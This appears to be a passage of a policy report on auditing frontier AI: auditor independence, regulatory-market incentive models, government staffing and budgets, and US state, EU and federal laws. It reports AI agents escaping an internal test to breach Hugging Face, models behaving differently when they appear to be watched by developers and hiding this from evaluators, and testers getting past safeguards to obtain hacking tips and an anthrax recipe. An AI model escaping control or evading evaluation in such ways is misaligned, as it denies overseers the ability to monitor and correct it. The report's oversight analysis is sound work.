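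American air travel became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated part of its work, so the case doesn't show that all delegation is dangerous. Officials can rely on a company's engineers for routine checks as long as the officials themselves understand the most dangerous parts of the design and can question the people who built them.

### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profit organisations to do most of the auditing. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR, and might gain from more demand for audits. Their proposal includes four "AI Assurance Levels", which show how much the auditor had to rely on the company's own claims.

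| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the best current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | All developers of frontier AI, as a starting point |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
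| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No audit possible today can therefore rule out that a determined developer is hiding something important. For now, this limits how far independent checking can reduce the uncertainty or the harm (premise 4). An audit can still find carelessness in a company that is not trying to deceive anyone.

They want auditors to examine not only released models but also security, internal uses of AI and how managers make decisions. The breach of Hugging Face supports this, because the agents escaped from an internal test and an audit of only OpenAI's products would have missed the danger. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the company changed the model.

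To keep auditors independent, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay its auditor, but do not settle on one. The results from Gujarat make this a serious gap, because an auditor who discloses a conflict of interest still has a reason to please the client.

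### Regulatory markets

Under another proposal, called regulatory markets, private firms would do even more. The government would set safety targets, license private regulators, and require each developer to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking whether developers met the targets. But developers might prefer the regulator least likely to find problems, so the proposal's success depends heavily on how the government rewards regulators for good work.

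*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this question with a mathematical model in which AI companies race to develop a new technology and can go faster by skipping safety work. If skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast, society is better off with caution once the chance of disaster exceeds one in three. Without regulation, companies that learn from one another's success settle on caution only when the chance exceeds about 78 per cent. Between those two figures, a good regulator can make society better off.

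In the main example, a private regulator that does its job well spends 1 unit per company and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while one that does it badly spends nothing and catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face, and in the cases where regulation is useful, they behave safely only if they face a good one.

Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for every unsafe company a regulator catches. A good regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and loses the 1 that good oversight costs. A bad one breaks even. Regulators learn to do the job badly, and companies return to taking risks. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying 1.2 for every company a regulator oversees, and taking the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. A good regulator then earns 0.2 and a bad one earns nothing.

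This works only if the government discovers what the regulators miss. If it discovered only half of the missed cases, a bad regulator would keep an average of 0.6 and earn more than a good one. The government would then have to pay more than 2 per company to make good work more profitable than bad work. In general, the payment must exceed 1/q, where q is the share of missed cases that the government discovers. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, so the market would add to public capacity rather than replace it.

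They also find that harm to outsiders strengthens the case for regulatory markets. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. If outsiders also suffer harm worth, for example, 20 per cent of society's gain from getting the technology early, good private regulators improve welfare in many more situations. The loss from slowing down harmless companies matters less, so the government can afford to pay regulators more.

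But this result supports regulation more clearly than it supports private regulators. When Bova and colleagues compare private regulators with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies, the government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour. Private regulators do better overall only because they hold back fewer companies when the risk is low, and that advantage shrinks as the harm to outsiders grows. Assuming equal skill may favour the government, though, because a market for private regulators is meant to find better methods.

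### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues see these promises as a response to public and political pressure. Such evaluators could examine models before release and question the people who built them. They might also notice connections that staff miss, such as those between the warning signs that separate OpenAI teams saw before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI's own managers could also have connected those signs, so access alone does not guarantee that evaluators would.

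Developers still decide which evaluators to invite and on what terms, and Kalkar and colleagues object that the arrangement relies on the developers' goodwill. Evaluators have a reason to soften a critical report if they expect it to end the arrangement. Those who work beside the developer's staff every day may also come to see problems as the staff do.

By the autumn, the main dispute was over who controls publication of these evaluators' findings. Kalkar and colleagues consider company control a threat to the evaluators' independence. METR's earlier work at OpenAI had raised the same problem, because the company could redact or block parts of what the investigators published.

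Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A report might describe an unrepaired security flaw, explain how to bypass a model's safeguards or reveal a trade secret to a competitor. But a company that can suppress a finding for these reasons can also suppress one that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which it has done.

Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing findings in tiers. The company and the body that oversees the auditors would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. The company could dispute the findings, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record. An arbitrator would settle arguments over access. Evaluators could also formally report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion,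 so withholding evidence would no longer help a company pass.

These rules would need legal force, because a developer that has volunteered for an evaluation can withdraw if it dislikes the arbitrator's decision. Legal force matters even more when a finding concerns danger to outsiders, who have no contract with the developer or the evaluator.

### Audits that create false confidence

A bad audit can be worse than none. In the earlier example, releasing a harmless model gains 10 units and releasing a dangerous one loses 100. Someone who put the chance of danger at 20 per cent would release the model only if it passed a test. Suppose a lenient auditor passes every harmless model but catches only 10 per cent of dangerous ones. Anyone who trusted this auditor would lose 10 units on average, whereas not releasing the model would lose nothing.

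The damage from false confidence depends on what people would have done without the audit. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent, releasing the model untested would be worth 4.5 units. Even the lenient auditor would raise that to 5, because it catches a few dangerous models and stops no harmless ones. False confidence is therefore most harmful when a pass prompts the release of a model that would otherwise have been withheld, or leads hospitals and other potential victims to neglect their own defences.

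Auditors can reduce the problem by stating clearly what they tested. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use of the system that the auditor examined. They also want the overseeing body to recheck a random sample of audits and stop giving work to auditors whose conclusions repeatedly lack support.

### Dependence and a shared outlook

A client can also influence an auditor by buying other services from it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would bar evaluators from selling advice on fixing the problems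 they find.

Auditors and developers may think alike even when no money is at stake. There are few qualified evaluators, and many have worked for the leading developers or belong to the same social circles. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this will produce a "monoculture" in which everyone looks for the same dangers. If all evaluators worried about pathogens and none understood electricity grids, assigning them at random would not help.

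Public auditors would not solve this problem either, because governments recruit from the same small group. A better remedy is to include people from other fields, such as hospital security staff or grid engineers, who know how an attack would affect their systems. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding test cases among evaluators' ordinary work to see whether the evaluators perform as well when they don't know they are being checked. For example, the overseeing body could plant a known fault in a model and see which evaluators find it.

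### The slowness of public bodies

Developers can replace a model within months, so an official report on the old one may arrive too late to be useful. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies cannot expand as fast as a market. They suggest that governments keep a list of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance, to call on at short notice. The task is also more manageable because there are few frontier developers, although Stein and colleagues still think a large country might need hundreds of staff.

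Public bodies can work faster if they have enough money. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews of new medicines. According to the US Government Accountability Office (2002), the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. A regulator that relies on such fees may become too eager to satisfy the companies that pay them, so its budget should not depend on how many products it approves.

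Even 14 months would be far too long to wait for each new AI model. A public auditor could avoid some of the delay by examining a company's security and test environments continuously. When a new model was ready, the auditor would then need to test only what had changed. Private auditors could run the standard benchmarks, so that officials could concentrate on the few tests in which a mistake could harm many outsiders.

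## How much auditing capacity do governments need, and how much do they have?

A government that wants to run the most sensitive tests itself and supervise private auditors for the rest needs people who can do both. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of full-time staff for this.

### Where "hundreds" comes from

One estimate of how many government auditors AI needs takes the number of officials who audit firms in other American industries, divides it by each industry's yearly revenue, and multiplies by $25 billion, the revenue of generative AI in the United States in 2024. For aircraft, it starts with two offices of the Federal Aviation Administration that employ about 6,500 people, and assumes from the offices' lists of duties that 1,822 of them do something like auditing. The commercial aircraft industry earned about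 $63 billion, which gives 29 auditors per billion dollars, or about 720 for AI.

| Industry | Auditing staff | Revenue | Staff per $1 billion | Range for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 67 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Civil aircraft | 1,822 | $63 billion | 29 | 600 to 900 |
| Cybersecurity of electricity grids | 11 | $0.81 billion | 14 | 250 to 400 |
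| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100 to 200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.2 | Under 30 |

Auditing AI would require hundreds of officials only if AI resembles the more dangerous and concentrated industries. If it resembles securities ratings, about five would be enough.

The nuclear figure is the least reliable. Dividing 36 by 0.36 gives 100, not 67, so the estimate for AI should have been 2,500. The revenue figure also covers only what nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity. They sell about $30 billion of electricity a year, and using that amount instead would reduce the estimate for AI to about 30 inspectors. The figures for aircraft and medical devices are more reliable because they use the sales of the whole industry, and they imply somewhere between 100 and 900 inspectors for AI.

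Stein and colleagues call this "only a first, simplistic estimate" and warn that an industry's size may not reflect its demand for audits. They also asked 11 experts, three of whom worked for AI developers, how much labour it would take to audit one model if the risks proved critical. Four kinds of test would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks by specialists, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider social effects. Together, these tests would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Ten major models or updates a year would keep 33 to 333 people working full-time.

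AI revenue has grown a great deal since 2024, but the need for auditors has not grown in proportion. That need depends more on how many developers there are, how often they change their models and how many dangers the auditors look for. If revenue rose tenfold, the aircraft comparison would call for 7,200 auditors, but a model with ten times as many paying customers needs about the same tests of whether it helps users with pathogens. Revenue still matters somewhat, because more customers bring more accidents to investigate and more uses to understand. The experts also gave their estimates in early 2024, before auditors had to worry much about agents that work for hours inside a company's own network.

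### What three governments have

Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The institute's website lists over 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the British institute's total staff at about 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of "roughly 100 employees", which probably counts only technical staff. It also reports that the institute has £360 million of government backing, compared with about $10 million a year for its American counterpart. The article doesn't state what period the British sum covers, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Spread over four years, the sum would be about $120 million a year, still about 12 times the American budget.

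That counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its funding at $11 million in the 2026 fiscal year and the request for 2027 at $28 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million, while IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and says it needs at least $84 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $11 million would pay for 44 people, with nothing left for computing. At the same rate, $84 million would pay for 336 people, which is roughly consistent with the estimate of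 "hundreds".

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Commission vice-president Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament, in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, that the Commission was aiming for 202 full-time staff by the end of 2025. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the most advanced models have 71 people between them, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. That would bring the total to about 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How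 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical; about 250 in all in August 2025 | No headcount in NIST's budget slides | Over 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units |
| Technical share | About 36 per cent in August 2025 | Not in the slides | Most of the safety unit's 40-odd people |
| Budget | £360 million, period not stated | $11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Not in the Commission's staffing reply |
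| Computing power | Promised priority access to national AI supercomputers in 2023; amount used not stated | Not in the slides | Not in the staffing reply |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory on request since August 2026 |

The body with the most technical staff therefore has no legal right to see a model. The AI Office has had formal powers to investigate since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), but it has fewer specialists to use them.

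### How many private evaluators are there?

The private organisations are small too. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had a few dozen employees in 2025. No exam or professional register defines who is a qualified AI auditor, so nobody can count them the way one counts accountants. Lawfare calls the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models small and the pool of independent evaluators "thinner still".

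One reason for the shortage is that an audit needs many kinds of specialist. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the developer's team role for role, since nobody can audit a role they don't understand. If developing a model involves 12 specialisms, permanent audit teams at five developers would need at least 60 auditors in total. Some of those specialisms may have only a handful of experts outside the companies.

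### What one thorough examination takes

The inquiry into the breach of Hugging Face is among the best-documented examinations of a developer. The three outside investigators spent only a combined 18 working days at OpenAI. Their share of the work was small because OpenAI supplied the records. OpenAI's own investigation used an estimated $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. The lower figure is more than a third of CAISI's budget for 2026, and the higher one exceeds it. A government would struggle to afford the computing needed to repeat such an investigation without relying on the company.

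Most pre-release tests need fewer resources, depending on what the auditor wants to know. Finding one way round a safeguard can take a small team a day. The British institute's specialists needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. For another model, four experts used an algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts until the model gave them a recipe for anthrax. Measuring how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory takes longer, and the trial by Hong and colleagues needed 153 participants and eight weeks.

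Saving money on computing can make a model look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's July 2026 warning that cheap tests may understate what models can do in cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a model has a one in 20 chance of succeeding on each attempt at an attack, the chance of seeing no success is 60 per cent after ten attempts and 5 per cent after 60. At $1,000 per attempt, making 60 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $6 million.

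### Pay and security clearances

Apart from senior leaders, the British institute's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Most agencies can't afford to match those offers. Paying 300 people $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about 27 times CAISI's budget. Governments therefore rely on people who will accept less for a while out of public spirit. That can work, but if they stay for two years on average, a team of 100 has to replace 50 people every year.

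To be independent, recruits may have to give up shares as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. An engineer with shares in a developer would also have to choose between the shares and the job.

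Security clearances further reduce the number of available auditors. Auditors who examine a model's internal workings may learn how to build a weapon or steal the model, so Stein and colleagues want them cleared. Vetting can take months and is harder for foreigners, who make up a large share of AI researchers in Britain and America. The head of the British team that attacks models' safeguards is an American. The AI Office could not easily have hired him, because its posts require European citizenship. Its recruits must also be willing to live in Brussels, and Transformer reports that the best European specialists often prefer London, Paris or the United States.

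### Access and time before release

Staff and computers are of little use without access to the models and to information about how they were trained. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. Its researchers still get no information about how developers train their leading models, so they can measure what a finished model does but cannot check whether a flaw in training might have taught it to hide something.

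The breach of Hugging Face began in an internal test, so access to released products, or to models just before release, would not have helped an auditor prevent it. The auditor would have needed to see the test environment and talk to the people running it. Chiodo says that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

Auditors have little time to examine each model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. If a full examination takes 50 person-months of work, a team of 50 could examine 12 models a year, provided they arrive one a month. If three developers finish their models in the same month, the government would have to employ 150 people, skip two thirds of the work or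 ask two companies to wait. Such clusters are likely because companies hurry to answer their competitors' releases.

A fixed deadline makes understaffing more dangerous. MeriTalk describes a November 2026 bill that would require the National Security Agency to review a model within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency does not finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but if the agency has too few staff to meet it, a dangerous model could be released before its review is complete.

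### Methods that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. Testing methods stay current for longer, but they still become outdated faster than committees can standardise them. International standards usually take a few years to write, and Krywko reports that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit.

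An auditing method can stop working as models change. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models change their behaviour slightly depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user seems to be an AI company's employee. Evaluators could sometimes catch this in older models because their written reasoning mentioned who the user was, but newer models no longer include such remarks. An official procedure that relied on looking for them would now give false reassurance.

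Governments could standardise audit reports before they standardise the tests. A rule could require every auditor to state the model version, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring method. The rule would remain useful after the tests changed, and another auditor could see whether a model had passed because it was safe or because the test used too few attempts or too little computing power.

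### Can a public body ever keep pace?

Governments do not need to match the developers' research staff, because an auditor does not have to build the model. Sceptics are right that governments cannot match it, and they can point out that developers will always have more money, more computers and earlier knowledge of their models. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that the speed of the technology relative to governments keeps her up at night. But governments have several ways to get more from a small staff.

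Governments can borrow experts. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60, and CAISI invited outside specialists to register their interest in March 2026 (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). But part-time experts add limited capacity. If 60 experts each give one day a week, they do the work of 12 full-time staff. Some will also have ties to the companies they are judging.

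Governments can also require developers to produce the evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests that governments collect data on accidents, on which industries use a model, and on how much freedom applications give it to use other software. Voluntary requests may get information mainly from the most cooperative companies, while compulsory reporting needs officials who know what to ask for and have time to analyse the answers.

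The same approach could work for tests. Suppose a developer has to run 1,000 tests and hand over the records, and officials repeat 50 chosen at random. If the developer had falsified 10 per cent of its results, and a repeat always exposed a false one, the officials would have a 99.5 per cent chance of catching at least one while doing a twentieth of the work. But repeating a badly designed test only reproduces its mistakes, so officials would still have to design some tests of their own.

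Supervised private auditors take over routine work from the government, but they recruit from the same small group of specialists. If a new private firm hires 20 people from the British institute, the country has no more auditing capacity than before. Private firms add capacity only if they train newcomers or attract people who would never have worked for a government.

Countries can avoid duplicating one another's work. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore, among others, have institutes similar to Britain's AI Security Institute, which reports on an international network that works on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. If eight countries each assigned ten people to test the same model for the same danger, they would use 80 people. They would need 24 if one country assigned ten people to run the tests and the other seven each assigned two to check the work.

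Sharing requires governments to trust one another with secrets, and the British institute keeps much of its research private. The United States may be moving in the same direction. In *CAISI Letter*, US senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, other countries may have to repeat tests that American officials have already done.

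Each of these methods still needs a core of officials who can tell a good test from a bad one. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a model for a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors, so covering five threats at once could take up to 60. At $250,000 each, 60 auditors would cost $15 million a year, excluding computing. That is more than CAISI's entire 2026 budget, but about half of what the administration has requested for 2027.

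## What oversight have governments set up, and what is said against it?

By early December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws aimed at frontier developers, while the US federal government still relied on voluntary agreements. These rules determine how officials may use their auditing capacity. Lawmakers also had to decide how much harm to third parties is too much, and what developers must do while the likelihood of that harm is unknown.

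### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines unacceptable harm by the size of a single accident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

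- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. The threshold of 50 people has no scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and so did the first version of New York's law. The amended New York text, in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has 50, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives 100.

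All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies.

| Regime | Unacceptable harm | Response to uncertainty | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
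| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Systemic risk" to health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | Developers test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents; officials can investigate | Not in the Act itself | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Over 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | Developers publish a risk plan and report incidents within 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
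| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus an outside check | Yearly from 2028 | As in New York |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No binding threshold | Developers may give the government early access | None | None |
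| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No binding threshold | Companies promise internal controls | Promised | None |

### Europe's wider standard

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, developers of such models have to evaluate them, test them by trying to provoke bad behaviour, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is harmless despite its size, but the duties apply until it succeeds. This is a mild form of precaution, since the developer has to look for dangers but does not need a licence.

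Because the Act has no minimum number of victims, it can cover dangers that the state laws miss. If employers across Europe used a model that rejected qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, nobody would die, but the harm to fundamental rights might be large enough to count. But a developer cannot tell in advance how much harm is enough, and a small enforcement staff has to judge.

Fines can also be much larger in Europe than in California. A company with worldwide sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in Europe, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer that cared only about profit would pay $1 million to release a product worth $100 million. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

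The Act is less clear about how far it applies inside a company's own laboratory. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from development. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether it covers a test like the one that led to the breach of Hugging Face.

### Evidence first in California

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not set a level of safety that models must reach. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and it collects evidence that later laws can use.

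Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, some of which the public never sees. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised yearly reports on serious incidents, and another department will review whether the law still covers the right models and companies.

The law relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives no official the right to test a model, and developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. The earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, to give the new profession time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement. A company can also break its own plan only if the plan contains definite promises, so companies have a reason to write vague plans. New York's wording is slightly stricter here, because it requires developers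 to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

California has begun to prepare for AI audits without requiring them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and forbids anyone not on it to sell or conduct AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licences for auditors. These measures build auditing capacity before legislators decide how much to use it, much as Winter and Bullock recommend.

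### Supervisors in New York, auditors in Illinois

New York adds a permanent supervisor, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive the incident reports and risk summaries. Large developers will share the office's running costs and must each file a statement naming their main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The state will therefore have staff who study frontier developers every year, which is useful even before anyone knows how dangerous the models are.

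Illinois is the first state to require audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay must not depend on what it finds, though the developer chooses and pays it. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid it from copying them or taking notes.

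The Illinois auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law, which includes following its own risk plan, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not have to judge whether the plan would prevent a disaster. If a company's plan allowed staff to ignore a security alert for two weeks, and they did, the auditor could still report full compliance. Illinois officials will also receive the report with the developer's redactions, so they may not see the evidence behind a worrying conclusion.

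### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval before release. In September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

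A voluntary agreement can still produce useful information, as METR's work at OpenAI has. But according to premise 3, developers have too little reason to look for harm to others, and an agreement they can leave without penalty gives them little more reason to do so.

### The bills after the elections

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They take control in January, when any bills the old Congress has not passed will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for AI safety rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing as uncertain, because Trump is still president. If everyone voted, overriding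 his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

| Proposal | Danger that allows intervention | Who could stop a model | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Imminent risk of harm to over 50 people or over $1 billion of damage | Secretary of Commerce, with court review | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
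| American AI Security Act | Abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release generally depends on following the National Security Agency's advice | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Certain serious incidents outside tests | Department of Homeland Security | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act, from three listed causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Anthropic was showing it to lawmakers in October |

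The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in three years would also need a public risk plan and a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a government-licensed assessor.

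These assessors would have a harder job than the auditors in Illinois, because they would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing technical standards into law, because assessors can change their methods as the models change. An assessor would have to explain to the government how it would keep its methods up to date, and could lose its licence if they became obsolete.

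Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given both the probability and size of that risk. This is the same calculation as for the hypothetical release worth $100 million that could cause a $15 billion disaster. An assessor who put the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 would pass the model, while one who put it at one in 100 would not. The bill therefore leaves the assessor to estimate the unknown probability without making it any easier to do so.

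A test that compares a model's total benefits with its expected harm also doesn't show whether an additional safeguard is worth its cost. A model whose benefits exceeded its expected harm would pass without a $10 million safeguard, even if that safeguard would prevent $80 million of the harm.

The bill gives assessors a reason to be strict. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But it would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. This immunity protects small firms from claims they could never pay, but it also removes one penalty for careless work.

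Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would instead rely on a public body, the National Security Agency. Developers would give the agency access to a model before release, along with information about its training, its safety tests and their plans for it. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Anthropic's proposal is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October Politico report, lists its three causes as a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

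Congress also has to decide what happens to the state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants a federal minimum that states could exceed, though no new text had appeared by late November. Her version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

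Other members of Congress want to strengthen liability or go much further than audits. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, which could help victims like Hugging Face. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

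### What the thresholds leave out

No report on the Hugging Face breach suggests that anybody was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. In California, New York and Illinois, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether its agents had done so. All three states might therefore receive no report of the breach, which is the best-documented escape so far. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control, even if it injured nobody.

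The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured tests and only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and one of the models was unreleased.

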